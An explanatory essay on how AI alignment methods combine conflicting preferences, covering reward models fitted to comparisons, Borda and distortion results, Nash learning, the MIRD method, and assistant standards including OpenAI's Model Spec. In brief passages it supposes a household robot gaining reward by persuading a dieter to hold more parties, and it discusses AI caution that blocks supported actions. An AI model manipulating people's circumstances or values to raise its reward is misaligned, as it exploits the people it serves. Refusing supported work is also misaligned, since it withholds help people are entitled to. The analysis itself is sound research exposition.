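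Accepting the failure is therefore reasonable when the scores are this crude. If Bob loses, he ends up somewhere he dislikes, wants to leave and disapproves of being, and most people would want better odds before they let a robot take that risk for them. The drawback of caution is that every type would gain on average if the robot accepted many such gambles and Bob could withstand the losses. If researchers measured each type through preferences between gambles, and those preferences followed expected utility theory, the squared-distance rule would be much harder to defend.

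A designer who accepts Harsanyi's conditions but can't settle on one set of weights can leave some options unranked instead of picking weights arbitrarily. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, in *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, extend the theorem to preferences that don't rank every pair of options, which they represent with a set of rules rather than a single weighted sum. Suppose a point of approving is worth between one and two points of liking or wanting. At every rate in that range, Bob's resisting sugar ranks below both eating it and never seeing it. Eating sugar ranks higher than never seeing it if the rate is under 5/3 and lower if the rate is over 5/3, so the robot would leave those two unranked.

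## How does current AI training combine preferences that conflict?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which all the leading labs use according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), already combines conflicting preferences. It fits one set of scores to many people's comparisons, and the fitting procedure settles any disagreement between those people. Developers seldom describe this as a rule for combining preferences.

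### From comparisons to scores

The formula that turns the gap between two answers' scores into a predicted choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(y) is the score of answer y, the model predicts that people will choose y over z with probability

σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

To find the scores, developers give every comparison in the data a penalty of

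log(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))).

The penalty is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the winner's score is 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it is 2 points lower. The best scores minimize the total penalty, which also makes the observed choices as likely as possible.

When developers train the language model on these scores, they add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal result, in which training multiplies the original probability of each answer y by e^(s × r(y)), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here r(y) is the answer's score, and s is a strength the developer chooses. If s is 10, a 0.3-point lead multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by about 20, so small mistakes in the scores can greatly change what the model writes.

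### How the scores settle a disagreement

Suppose 60 percent of annotators rank three answers a, b, c, and the other 40 percent rank them b, c, a. The table shows how often each answer wins when annotators follow their rankings.

| Answer | Against a | Against b | Against c | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| b | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| c | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

A majority prefers a to each of its rivals, but b has the highest average share of people preferring it to each rival. This average is the answer's Borda score, and it ranks the answers in the same order as the Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a reward model fitted to these comparisons ranks the answers by Borda score, so the model puts b first.

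At the best fit, no small change to an answer's score can reduce the total penalty. This requires the average win rate that the model predicts for each answer to equal its average in the data. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores must follow the order of the Borda scores. In the example, the best scores are about 0.31 for b, 0 for a and −1.24 for c. The model predicts that b beats a 58 percent of the time and c 82 percent of the time. Both predictions are wrong, since the true figures are 40 and 100 percent, but the average is 70 percent in both cases.

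The theorem assumes that every answer can have any score, that there are unlimited comparisons, and that annotators compare all the pairs equally often. (Siththaranjan and colleagues also add a small penalty for large scores, because an answer that never loses would otherwise have an infinite one.)

It isn't obvious that b is the wrong choice, since everyone ranks it first or second, while 40 percent rank a last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring answers that are broadly acceptable, and they mention the usual complaint that it favours bland ones. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, one group strongly prefers long summaries, an equally large group strongly prefers short ones, and a third group slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average value but the highest Borda score. The scores differ only slightly, at about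 0.503 against 0.498, but a large s would magnify the difference.

b's victory depends on c, which is harder to defend. If annotators compared only a with b, a would win. If developers draw answers for comparison at random, with a and b equally common, b wins when c makes up more than a fifth of the draws and a wins when it makes up less. The winner can therefore change without anyone changing their opinion of a or b, which breaks Arrow's independence condition for Borda. Language models tend to produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so the number of near-copies of c could decide whether a or b wins. As one remedy, Halpern and colleagues describe giving less weight to answers that have many similar ones, although someone then has to define "similar".

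*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* finds the same problem in a survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric car for their next vehicle. The researchers estimated how much each of three political groups valued each reply. "Not at all likely" had the highest average value, but "not too likely" had the highest Borda score, and a modest change in how often each reply appeared in comparisons put a different reply first. The researchers calculated this from survey data and a model of choice and did not test a language model, but the result shows that realistic disagreements can be close enough for sampling to affect the ranking.

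Routine data preparation can change the winner. Developers often replace the annotators' votes on each pair with the majority verdict before they fit the reward model. In the example, option a would then beat both rivals every time in the data, so it would win.

### When everyone agrees and the model doesn't

If everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer has the higher Borda score, so a reward model that could score each answer independently would respect unanimity. But developers can't give every possible answer its own score. A real reward model calculates scores from features of the text, so it can't change one answer's score without changing others.

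In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of the features. They proved that fitting such a model with the Bradley-Terry penalty, or any of many similar penalties, can violate unanimity.

In a version of their example, three answers are described by two features, with values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Two-thirds of the judges add the features together, so they value the answers at 3, 2 and 0. The other third want as little of the first feature as possible, so they value them at −2, −1 and 0. The two groups rank the answers in opposite orders. The middle answer therefore wins half of its comparisons, and the best fit places it halfway between the other two. A weighted sum of the features can do this only if the second feature has zero weight, and the best-fitting score is about 0.47 times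 the first feature.

Adding a near-copy of each answer hardly changes the fit. If the copy of (0, 0) is at (−0.01, 0.02), both groups value it 0.01 more than the original, but the reward model scores it slightly lower because it has less of the first feature.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) compares combining conflicting preferences to spending a limited budget. When judges disagree, those who preferred the lower-scored option add a heavy penalty to any large gap in scores, which keeps the scores from growing. The model uses its limited range of scores on comparisons that are common or involve large differences, so it may fail to reflect a unanimous preference between options that differ only slightly.

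Hollender and Kraiczy also consider the case where the judges are written principles. A reply could then score higher than another despite being less helpful and more toxic. The same problem can occur in more flexible models, including those where the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a neural network with one hidden layer, a fixed width and a suitable limit on its parameters. They conjecture that it can also occur in transformers, the kind of network behind most language models.

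Linear models respect unanimity if the comparisons cover every direction in the feature space evenly, all involve differences of the same size, and come from at least two judges with distinct preferences. If the sizes vary, the models can violate it. Real data won't meet these conditions, but developers could rescale the differences and give more weight to comparisons in rare directions.

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, instead add a correction to each answer's linear score, just large enough for the scores to respect unanimous and majority preferences. New answers have no correction, so they also train the linear score to violate fewer of these preferences by itself. On a dataset that recorded each annotator's labels, this linear score violated 16 percent fewer of them than the standard linear model.

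The proofs show that unanimity can fail, but they don't show how often. In the example above, the reversal would also barely matter to the judges, because the two answers are nearly identical. The more serious concern is that unanimity is about the weakest requirement one could place on a rule, and a developer who checks only the overall fit wouldn't notice that the model had violated it.

### What comparisons can't reveal

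A developer might want the answer that gives people the most value in total. Comparisons alone can't always identify that answer, even with unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores.

Suppose everyone in one town values a 0.41 points more than b. In another town, 80 percent of people value a 1.1 points more, and 20 percent value b 6 points more. If each person chooses between a and b with Bradley-Terry noise, about 60 percent of choices favour a in both towns, so a reward model would be trained on essentially the same data from each. But on average a is worth 0.41 points more than b in the first town, and about 0.32 points less in the second.

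Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most users come from well-off families and would slightly rather not read about a grant for low-income students, but a few need the grant badly. The reward model learns to favor answers that leave the grant out, although mentioning it would do more good overall.

They also prove that the reward model does rank answers by average value if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same pattern for every answer, which is a fairly strong condition. The grant example doesn't meet this condition because people's need for the grant varies much more than their need for most advice.

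Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much value a method can lose. Its distortion is the highest average value that any system could provide, divided by the average value that the method provides, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that people may get only half of what was possible. They assume that each person values every answer between 0 and 1 and chooses y over z with probability σ(β × (value of y − value of z)). If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

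(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

The problem gets worse when people choose more reliably, which corresponds to a larger β. When β is small, someone who barely prefers an answer often picks the other one, so the frequency of each choice is some evidence of how strongly people feel. That evidence mostly disappears when β is large, because people then pick their favourite almost every time, whether it is slightly better or much better.

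Reinforcement learning from human feedback does worse than this minimum. Without the penalty for moving away from the original model, its distortion grows at least as fast as β, which is about twice the minimum, and no faster than β². If the new model has to stay close to the original, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. If developers also choose the two answers in a comparison together rather than independently, the distortion can be arbitrarily large whatever the value of β.

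These are worst cases, and ordinary losses may be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. A method that served everyone from the same mixture of coffees had an average distortion of 1.28 for the group it served worst. Their own method, which could serve people differently based on their groups, reduced this to 1.08.

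### Choosing at random

If one majority prefers answer A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A, then a majority will prefer some other answer to whichever one is chosen. A maximal lottery avoids this by picking an answer at random, with probabilities set so that no other answer or lottery beats it on average. When all three majorities are two-thirds, each answer has a probability of 1/3.

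The probabilities depend on the size of the majorities. If A beats B by 20 percentage points, B beats C by 60, and C beats A by 20, A gets a probability of 0.6 and the other two get 0.2 each. A gains from B's large margin over C because C is the only answer that beats A. When one answer beats every rival, the lottery always picks it, so it would pick a in the example with 60 and 40 percent of annotators, while the reward model picks b.

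Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to language models. Training compares the model's answers with those of other versions of itself, rather than fitting a score to each answer. It favours the version whose answers do best against any opponent. Gölz and colleagues show that the method's distortion is as low as any method can guarantee from one comparison per person, apart from terms that matter less as β grows. This guarantee holds even if the trained model has to stay close to the original.

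The guarantee doesn't mean a is always better than b. If everyone in the example values their first, second and third choices at 1, 0.5 and 0, b averages 0.7 and a averages 0.6. But if the larger group thinks b is hardly better than c, a could easily have the higher average.

### Recording who gave which label

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* divides people into types, each with its own reward function. Under mild conditions, the only suitable target for a single model to maximise for all types is a weighted sum of their rewards. If every person has equal weight, this sum is the average reward across people.

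Choices reveal the differences between someone's rewards, but not where zero is. Suppose one type values x at 5 and y at 1, and another values x at 2 and y at 4. A rule that maximises the lowest reward picks x, because the lowest reward is 2 for x and 1 for y. Adding 10 to both of the first type's rewards changes none of that type's choices, but the rule now picks y, because the lowest reward is still 2 for x but is now 4 for y. The sum of the two types' rewards favours x by 2 points in both cases.

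Reaching the average takes information about who gave which label, since anonymous comparisons can't tell the two towns apart. Even a little information helps. If each comparison comes with a second one from the same person, a developer can estimate how much people differ and correct for it. Writing m for the average difference in reward between two answers and V for how much that difference varies between people, the share who choose the better answer is roughly

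σ(m) + ½ × σ″(m) × V,

where σ″ measures how sharply the curve σ bends. Standard training leaves out the second term, which is harmless only when people mostly agree or the curve is nearly straight.

Two comparisons per person can also separate indifference from conflict. Imagine one population that doesn't care whether it gets a or b, and another in which half the people strongly prefer each. Both split evenly when everyone answers once. If everyone answers twice, the indifferent people contradict themselves about half the time and the others almost never do. (This works only if people consider the question afresh, because an indifferent person who remembers the first answer may simply repeat it.)

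In more general results, Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to work out the whole distribution of preferences, under certain assumptions about how preferences relate to an answer's features. Asking each person to pick the best of three answers can provide similar information, and the time people take to choose may also help. A developer could then pursue aims other than the highest total, such as avoiding answers that some people hate.

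The training method has to take into account which answers came from the same person, though. Gölz and colleagues show that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback and Nash learning can't get below the lower limit on distortion even when each person makes several comparisons, because both methods pool the answers.

Some methods train a language model directly on comparisons without first fitting a reward model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that even when every type labels every pair, such a method can reach the right target only by discarding every comparison on which the types disagree. To use all the data, developers have to train a separate reward model for each type, which costs more.

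Separate models also make it possible to set limits on harm. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each person's values are a weighted sum of known features. It shows how to find the system with the highest total value among those that leave no person or group below a chosen limit. It measures value relative to choosing at random, which supplies the zero point that choices alone don't reveal.

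### One annotator with several attitudes

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the Borda theorem for any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a choice but doesn't reach the reward model. Their examples include the annotator's identity, the day of the week and the criterion used for the comparison. The theorem therefore applies even when all the comparisons come from one person.

An annotator's attitude at the moment of choosing would count too. She might label by what she likes on one occasion and by what she approves of on another, and a record of which answer won wouldn't show which she used. If annotators do switch like this, the theorem implies that the reward model combines their liking and approving by Borda score. None of these studies tested whether annotators switch, so that part is an inference.

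The dieter's liking ranks cake, fruit and the biscuit as the larger group ranks answers a, b and c, and his approving ranks them as the smaller group does. If he goes by liking in 60 percent of comparisons and by approving in the rest, fruit has the highest Borda score, at 0.7. But if a point of liking counts the same as a point of approving, cake averages 5.6 on his scores from 0 to 10 and fruit averages 5.2. The reward model also ranks cake first if the biscuit rarely appears in the comparisons.

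He might instead weigh both attitudes every time. If the weights stay the same, his choices come from a single score and the Bradley-Terry model can describe them well. Offering him cake or the biscuit could help tell whether he weighs both attitudes or switches between them. Suppose he picks cake over fruit 60 percent of the time and fruit over the biscuit almost always. A single score predicts that he will almost always pick cake over the biscuit too, whereas switching between attitudes predicts 60 percent.

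The closest experiment used a dataset in which annotators had judged half of the comparisons by the answers' helpfulness and the other half by their harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, without labeling which criterion applied in the combined data. They then measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards.

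| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with annotators about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, unlabelled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on the combined data made a compromise between helpfulness and harmlessness that nobody had chosen. Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. In one version, the answers' features explained 89 percent of the variation in scores for helpfulness and 77 percent for harmlessness, but only 53 percent for the combined data. A developer could use a drop like this to detect that labels mix several criteria, but not to identify those criteria.

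The experiment shows what happens when developers pool two criteria. Because the annotators were told which one to use, it doesn't show that people mix liking and approving when nobody tells them what to judge. Pooling ratings from different times could also mix the two. Liang and colleagues found that shoppers rated a chatbot differently before and after they learned the outcome, and a reward model trained on the pooled ratings could not distinguish the two sets.

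The simplest remedy is to ask the dieter separate questions, such as which dessert he enjoyed more and which he thinks he should have had, and to keep the answers separate. This is equivalent to recording who gave each label, but it doesn't settle how to combine the results. Adding the scores would give more weight to whichever attitude is more consistent, because the Bradley-Terry model measures the strength of a preference by how consistently someone chooses. If the dieter picks cake in 95 percent of the questions about enjoyment and fruit in 99 percent of those about what he should eat, the gaps in score are about 2.9 and 4.6. His approval of fruit would then outweigh his enjoyment of cake, even if it were only a mild opinion that rarely varied.

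A maximal lottery would avoid comparing scores, but it wouldn't necessarily protect Bob's diet. With one vote for each attitude, eating sugar won both pairwise votes, so the lottery would choose it every time. A limit on harm looks more useful, because the robot could maximise the total while keeping Bob's approval above some minimum over the month. Wojtowicz and colleagues designed such limits for people, but applying them to attitudes would require a common scale and someone to choose the minimum.

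## What can an AI do when no combination rule is trusted?

Every rule so far needs something a designer may not have, such as an exchange rate between liking and approving, or a reason to give cravings equal weight. A designer who distrusts all the rules can build an AI that stays uncertain about what a person values, keeps options open and asks the person. Alternatively, the designer can hold the AI to standards of good assistance instead of treating preferences as the target.

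### Alice's toast

Rohin Shah suggested in *Future directions for ambitious value learning* that an AI could assume that people's words and actions mostly point to the same values, and have rules for when they don't. He mentioned only one exploration of such conflicts, Nandi's post. Three years later he co-wrote another, *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021). It gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A system that learns from her words will be confident that she prefers toast, while one that learns from her choices will be confident that she prefers cake.

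Alice may have asked for toast only to impress her friends, or she may want to eat more healthily and pick cake in moments of weakness. Without deciding between these explanations, Krasheninnikov and colleagues conclude that at least one system is confidently wrong, so the AI should become less certain than either system.

Multiplying the two likelihoods can have the opposite effect, as it did when the dieter's choices and statements conflicted and the learner concluded that he was indifferent. Suppose one system estimates that Alice values cake 10 points more than toast, and the other that she values it 10 points less. Each treats its estimate as the truth plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Whatever cake's true lead is, at least one of these estimates would be almost impossible, so the product of the likelihoods is tiny everywhere. But Bayes' rule rescales the probabilities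 to add up to 1, so the least improbable leads, those near 0, get nearly all of the probability.

If the AI started with no view about the lead, it would estimate it at 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.71. It would be nearly certain that Alice hardly cares which she gets, although neither source supports this. The standard deviation would also be 0.71 if the two estimates had agreed, so the conflict doesn't make the AI any less confident. A better model of Alice's weaknesses would help, but nobody has a perfect one.

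### Mixing behaviour instead of rewards

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' alternative is called Multitask Inverse Reward Design, or MIRD. It starts with the two conflicting rewards and looks for others that would produce behaviour in between. For Alice, it works like this:

1. Pick a number *b* between 0 and 1 at random.
2. Simulate a set of dinners. Each dinner has a probability *b* of coming from a cook who follows the reward based on her words, and otherwise comes from one who follows the reward based on her choices.
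3. Apply inverse reinforcement learning to the whole set, as if one cook with one reward had made every dinner.
4. Save the reward this produces, and start again with a new *b*.

If *b* is 0.7, the simulation might produce seven plates of toast and three of cake. A single cook who chooses with Boltzmann noise (β = 1) would do this if toast were worth log(7/3), or about 0.85 points, more than cake. If the next set has two plates of toast and eight of cake, cake would be worth log(8/2), or about 1.39 points, more than toast. After many rounds, the saved rewards form a probability distribution over what Alice might value.

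MIRD guarantees that if the AI follows any one of the saved rewards, Alice does at least as well as she would under the worse of the two original ones. Suppose toast is really worth 8 to her and cake 5. A cook who makes toast 70 percent of the time gives her an average of 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.1, and any other mixture also falls between 5 and 8. The proof assumes that the AI chooses with the same amount of noise as the simulated cooks, and that the value to Alice is a weighted sum of features the system already measures. The guarantee is also worth little if both original rewards are bad, for example if they lead to toast and cake when Alice actually wants pasta.

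The designer still has to decide how to draw *b*. If values above and below one half are equally likely, words and choices get equal influence on average. A designer who trusts her words more can favour higher values. MIRD therefore still uses weights, but it applies them to behaviour, where their effect depends much less on the scale of each reward.

### Four requirements and seven methods

Krasheninnikov and colleagues set four requirements for a good distribution. The first is robustness to errors in individual features. If the two rewards give different weights to cake, toast and pasta, the right weight for cake may come from one and the right weight for toast from the other. The distribution should therefore include every such mix.

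It should also include the trade-offs in between. In another example, Alice can book flights that cost $1 and take 9 hours, $2 and 5 hours, $6 and 2 hours, or $9 and 1 hour. She says she wants the shortest flight, but she has usually chosen cheap ones. If an hour is worth $1 to her, the $2 flight is best, and if it is worth $2, the $6 flight is best. An assistant that considered only her words and her past choices would ask about the $1 and $9 flights and miss the two in the middle.

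The third requirement is that the distribution be informative. If both rewards lead a robot to use soap when it washes the dishes, the robot shouldn't have to ask about soap. The strong version applies to each feature separately, even when the rewards disagree about everything else. The medium version applies only when both rewards lead to the same behaviour overall, and the weak version only when every mix of their weights also leads to that behaviour.

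Finally, the distribution should be balanced, so that the behaviour each reward favours occurs about equally often. Otherwise an AI that tries to keep its options open will mostly protect one of them.

| Method | Strongest version of "informative" it meets | Includes every mix of weights | Includes trade-offs in between | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the two rewards | Medium | No | No | No |
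| Treat both as the truth plus noise | None | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weighted averages of the two rewards | Medium | No | No | Roughly |
| Weighted averages of every mix of weights | Weak | Yes | Yes | Roughly |
| One mix of weights at random | Weak | Yes | No | Yes |
| MIRD | Strong | No | No | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Weak | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The variant MIRD-IF simulates cooks for every mix of the two original rewards' weights, instead of just for the two rewards. This makes it more robust, but if the rewards disagree about 20 features, there are more than a million mixes to simulate.

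Only MIRD meets the strong version. Adding the rewards does not. Suppose one reward counts only taste and the other only health, and Alice can have a tasty hot meal, a healthy hot meal, or a cold meal that scores 0.8 on both. Optimizing either reward alone leads to a hot meal, which scores 1 on that reward. A system that adds the rewards serves the cold meal, which has the highest sum, at 1.6. MIRD would alternate between the two hot meals. This is useful if Alice likes her food hot, since both rewards lead to hot meals, but if she doesn't care about temperature, it rules out a good compromise.

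### Stopping at the dough

Krasheninnikov and colleagues put a simulated AI in a small kitchen to see how the seven methods affect its behaviour. The AI can turn flour into dough and then into cake or avocado toast, or turn flour directly into pasta. None of these steps can be undone.

The AI scores each action by its expected value, minus a penalty for the options it closes off:

Q(action) − λ × average of max(Q_R(do nothing) − Q_R(action), 0).

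Here Q is the AI's expected value from taking the action and then acting well, Q_R is the same value if R is the true reward, and the average is over all the rewards in the distribution. λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose there is dough for one dish, cake and toast are equally likely to be the right one, and the right dish is worth 1. Baking a cake has an expected value of 0.5. But it has a 50 percent chance of using up the dough for the toast Alice wanted, so with λ = 1 the penalty is also 0.5 and the score is 0. Waiting scores nearly 0.5, because the AI can still cook later. The AI therefore makes the dough, which both dishes need, and then waits.

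An earlier version of this idea penalised whole plans, which could discourage the AI from starting them. In this version, the AI can begin a plan and pause before the step that would close off an option.

In one test, the first reward gave cake 3 points and toast 0, the second gave toast 3 and cake 0, and both gave pasta 1. If both 3s were mistakes, pasta would be the right dish, so a robust AI should leave the flour unused. The AI did this under the four methods that include every mix of weights. It made dough under MIRD and under weighted averages of the two rewards, and it finished a dish when the rewards were added.

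However, neither reward alone would lead the AI to make pasta. If the AI should trust what the two rewards have in common, making dough is right and saving the flour is needlessly cautious. Making dough therefore counts as a failure of robustness but a success at being informative. To choose between MIRD and MIRD-IF, a designer needs some idea of how the two sources are likely to go wrong.

Too much caution can also stop an AI from doing something that both sources support. In another test, one reward gave cake 1 point, and the AI inferred the other reward from the kitchen, which already contained a cake. This suggested that somebody had wanted one, so the inferred reward for cake was about 0.1. Six of the methods led the AI to bake another cake. The method that treats both rewards as the truth plus noise estimated the value of cake at 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.71. This leaves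 about a 22 percent chance that Alice would rather have no cake, and the AI didn't bake.

The last test gave toast 1 point under one reward and cake between 0.01 and 0.7 under the other. Adding the rewards always produced toast. With MIRD and MIRD-IF, the larger reward determined the outcome least often. This is useful for combining preference types, because their scales are usually arbitrary. But sometimes the AI did nothing, because inverse reinforcement learning had given dough a negative reward.

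### When is it worth asking?

An AI that makes the dough and then stops is helpful only if someone then tells it what to make, and the kitchen experiments didn't include that step. Krasheninnikov and colleagues explain that existing methods for learning and acting at the same time needed too much computing and worked only where keeping options open didn't matter. They also point out that the AI can't just learn everything before it acts, since a robot shouldn't have to find out how someone wants their walls painted before it bakes them a cake.

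Whether the AI should ask depends on how sure it is and how much an interruption would bother Alice. Suppose the right dish is worth 10 to her, the wrong one is worth 0, and being interrupted by a question subtracts 1. If the AI thinks toast and cake are equally likely to be right, guessing is worth 5 on average and asking is worth 9, provided her answer is reliable, so it should ask. If it is 95 percent sure of one dish, guessing is worth 9.5, so it should cook that dish without asking.

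The value of asking also depends on how reliable the answer is. If the AI has no idea which dish is right and Alice's answers are correct only 60 percent of the time, asking is worth 6 − 1 = 5, the same as guessing. Her answer may be unreliable because it is another statement, and her statements are one of the two sources in doubt. If she asked for toast to impress her friends, she will probably ask for it again while they are in the room. The AI could learn more by asking in private, or by asking the next day whether she was glad she had the cake.

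Like other methods that look for one hidden reward, MIRD suits Alice if she was showing off, but it suits the dieter less well because both of his attitudes are real. The robot can still ask him what to serve tonight, and if it hasn't thrown the cake away, it can act on either answer. But his answer doesn't show that his other attitude was a mistake, so the robot shouldn't use it to rule that attitude out.

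### Shah's objection

Shah argues that uncertainty doesn't solve the underlying problem. Imagine that an AI has used all the evidence it could ever get about a person's values. If it is still unsure, it will average the remaining reward functions according to their probabilities and maximise the result. For example, if it gives a probability of 0.6 to the reward based on Alice's choices and 0.4 to the one based on her words, it will maximise

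0.6 × R(choices) + 0.4 × R(words).

This is a single function with fixed weights, the form Harsanyi's theorem requires. So the AI is still using a combination rule, with weights that reflect how likely each reward is to be the true one rather than how much it matters.

The reply is that uncertainty helps earlier, while the AI can still learn. An AI that is unsure of its reward then has a reason to save the flour and ask, while one that is sure does not. Shah accepts that uncertainty can be useful for other reasons and says that most researchers don't regard it as a solution to this problem.

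How long the benefit lasts depends on the AI's model of people. If the AI assumes that Alice's tastes can change, it will always have something left to learn. If its model is mistaken, it may become confident too early, as in the example with the two estimates 10 points either side of zero, and it will then stop asking while it still needs to.

Shah also mentions ways to make an AI rely less on a function that is slightly wrong. One is a quantilizer, which ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top few percent. If a robot applied this to 1,000 ordinary dinners and chose from the top 10 percent, a dinner that scored well only because of an error would have at most a 1 percent chance of being picked. But the robot would still need some rule to rank the dinners.

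### Standards for an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that preferences are the wrong target for an AI, however well it combines them. A person's preferences come from her values and reasons, and they change as she learns, reflects or adapts to her circumstances. An AI could aim for what she would want if she were better informed. This works when she has a fact wrong, but not when her values change and neither the old values nor the new ones are better informed. If the AI serves whatever she values now, it may have an incentive to change her values. If it combines the preferences of her past, present and future selves, it has to decide how much weight to give each.

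They accept that a reward function can work for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to make trade-offs. Alice's flight is an example. Using a separate reward function for each context in the rest of her life would resemble Nandi's suggestion that the rule should depend on the situation, but it would give an AI that adds up its rewards across contexts a reason to prefer some contexts to others. If the household robot can earn 10 points on a party evening and only 2 on a diet evening, it gains by persuading the dieter to throw more parties.

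One remedy is to have the AI rank all its options within any fixed sequence of contexts, but not rank one sequence against another. It would then have no consistent reason to prefer contexts such as parties. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is unclear how to build this into large systems.

Their main proposal is to align each AI with the standards that suit its role. They argue that developers already do something like this. An annotator who compares two answers usually judges which one follows the instructions better or is less harmful, and may not want either answer herself. Her choices are evidence about a standard, even though developers describe them as preferences.

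The standard for a general-purpose AI would be the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants, or that her preferences in one situation apply in another, without good reason. When she faces a choice between options that are hard to compare, it helps her understand them and doesn't pretend to know which is better. It respects her values and lets them develop without manipulating them, and these values can take priority over what she has just asked for. It also considers other people. If she wants to hurt someone out of anger, it may try to talk her out of it and may refuse to help.

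The robot would still need to learn what the dieter likes and approves of, but it could often act well without calculating which attitude outweighs the other. A good assistant wouldn't secretly hide his cake, whatever the scores are. It might offer to put the cake away and do so if he agrees.

### Who chooses the standards?

People disagree about what makes a good assistant, so choosing the standards looks like another combination problem. Some people would want a robot to remind them about their diet, and others would find this insulting. If the designers vote on the standards, they face all the difficulties of voting rules again.

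Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think everyone affected should negotiate the standards, and they don't offer a definitive list. They prefer agreement to adding up preferences, and allow that some people's objections should count for more. Suppose most users would enjoy an AI that can reproduce copyrighted stories. Copyright holders might still have a veto, either because mutual respect requires it or because everyone would accept such a policy after thinking it through. For judgements about harm, developers could give priority to the people most at risk.

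People may find it easier to agree on how an AI should behave than on values. For example, people who disagree about how to eat can still agree that a robot shouldn't hide food without permission. Different systems can also follow different standards, so a diet coach could be strict while a caterer is generous, which leaves fewer disputes to settle. But some disputes will remain, and any procedure for ending them is a rule for combining people's views.

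The standards can also conflict when only one person is involved. Suppose the dieter tells the robot on Monday not to serve him cake at Friday's party, whatever he says then, and on Friday he demands a slice. Respecting his deeper values seems to mean following Monday's instruction, while respecting his autonomy may mean following Friday's. The robot should take both seriously under the ideal of a good assistant, but someone, or the robot itself, still has to decide whether he gets the cake.

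### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

AI companies already write standards of this kind. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values. Its models should do what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open about what they do, support human agency and take care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in cases their instructions don't cover. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the revised document calls the model GPT instead of "the assistant".

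For immediate requests, OpenAI relies on a chain of command. The company sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* explains why. If the company trained its models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale.

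The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the new document with the old one and quotes a passage about deeper goals. OpenAI wants GPT to consider what the user seems to want now and how she might respond to more information or a chance to think. For example, GPT can point out that she might later regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". If GPT expects that she might not endorse her request on reflection, it should check with her.

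This is close to the first answer in that GPT should notice a possible conflict and ask. By Mowshowitz's account, GPT should also use a person's history to adjust its help, but not to override the details of a request. If Alice asks for toast, she should get toast, however often she has eaten cake. The dieter's party is a harder case because his instruction on Monday was a decision, not a prediction.

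Care and harm minimization are the closest of the five values to wellbeing. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes care as attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following relevant social and professional norms, and doing reliable work. Minimizing harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. GPT can therefore warn the dieter about the cake, but should generally leave the choice to him.

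In a change that bears on keeping options open, OpenAI now also lets users override the principle that GPT should control and communicate the side effects of its actions. Mowshowitz regrets this, although an AI model he consulted predicted it would make no practical difference.

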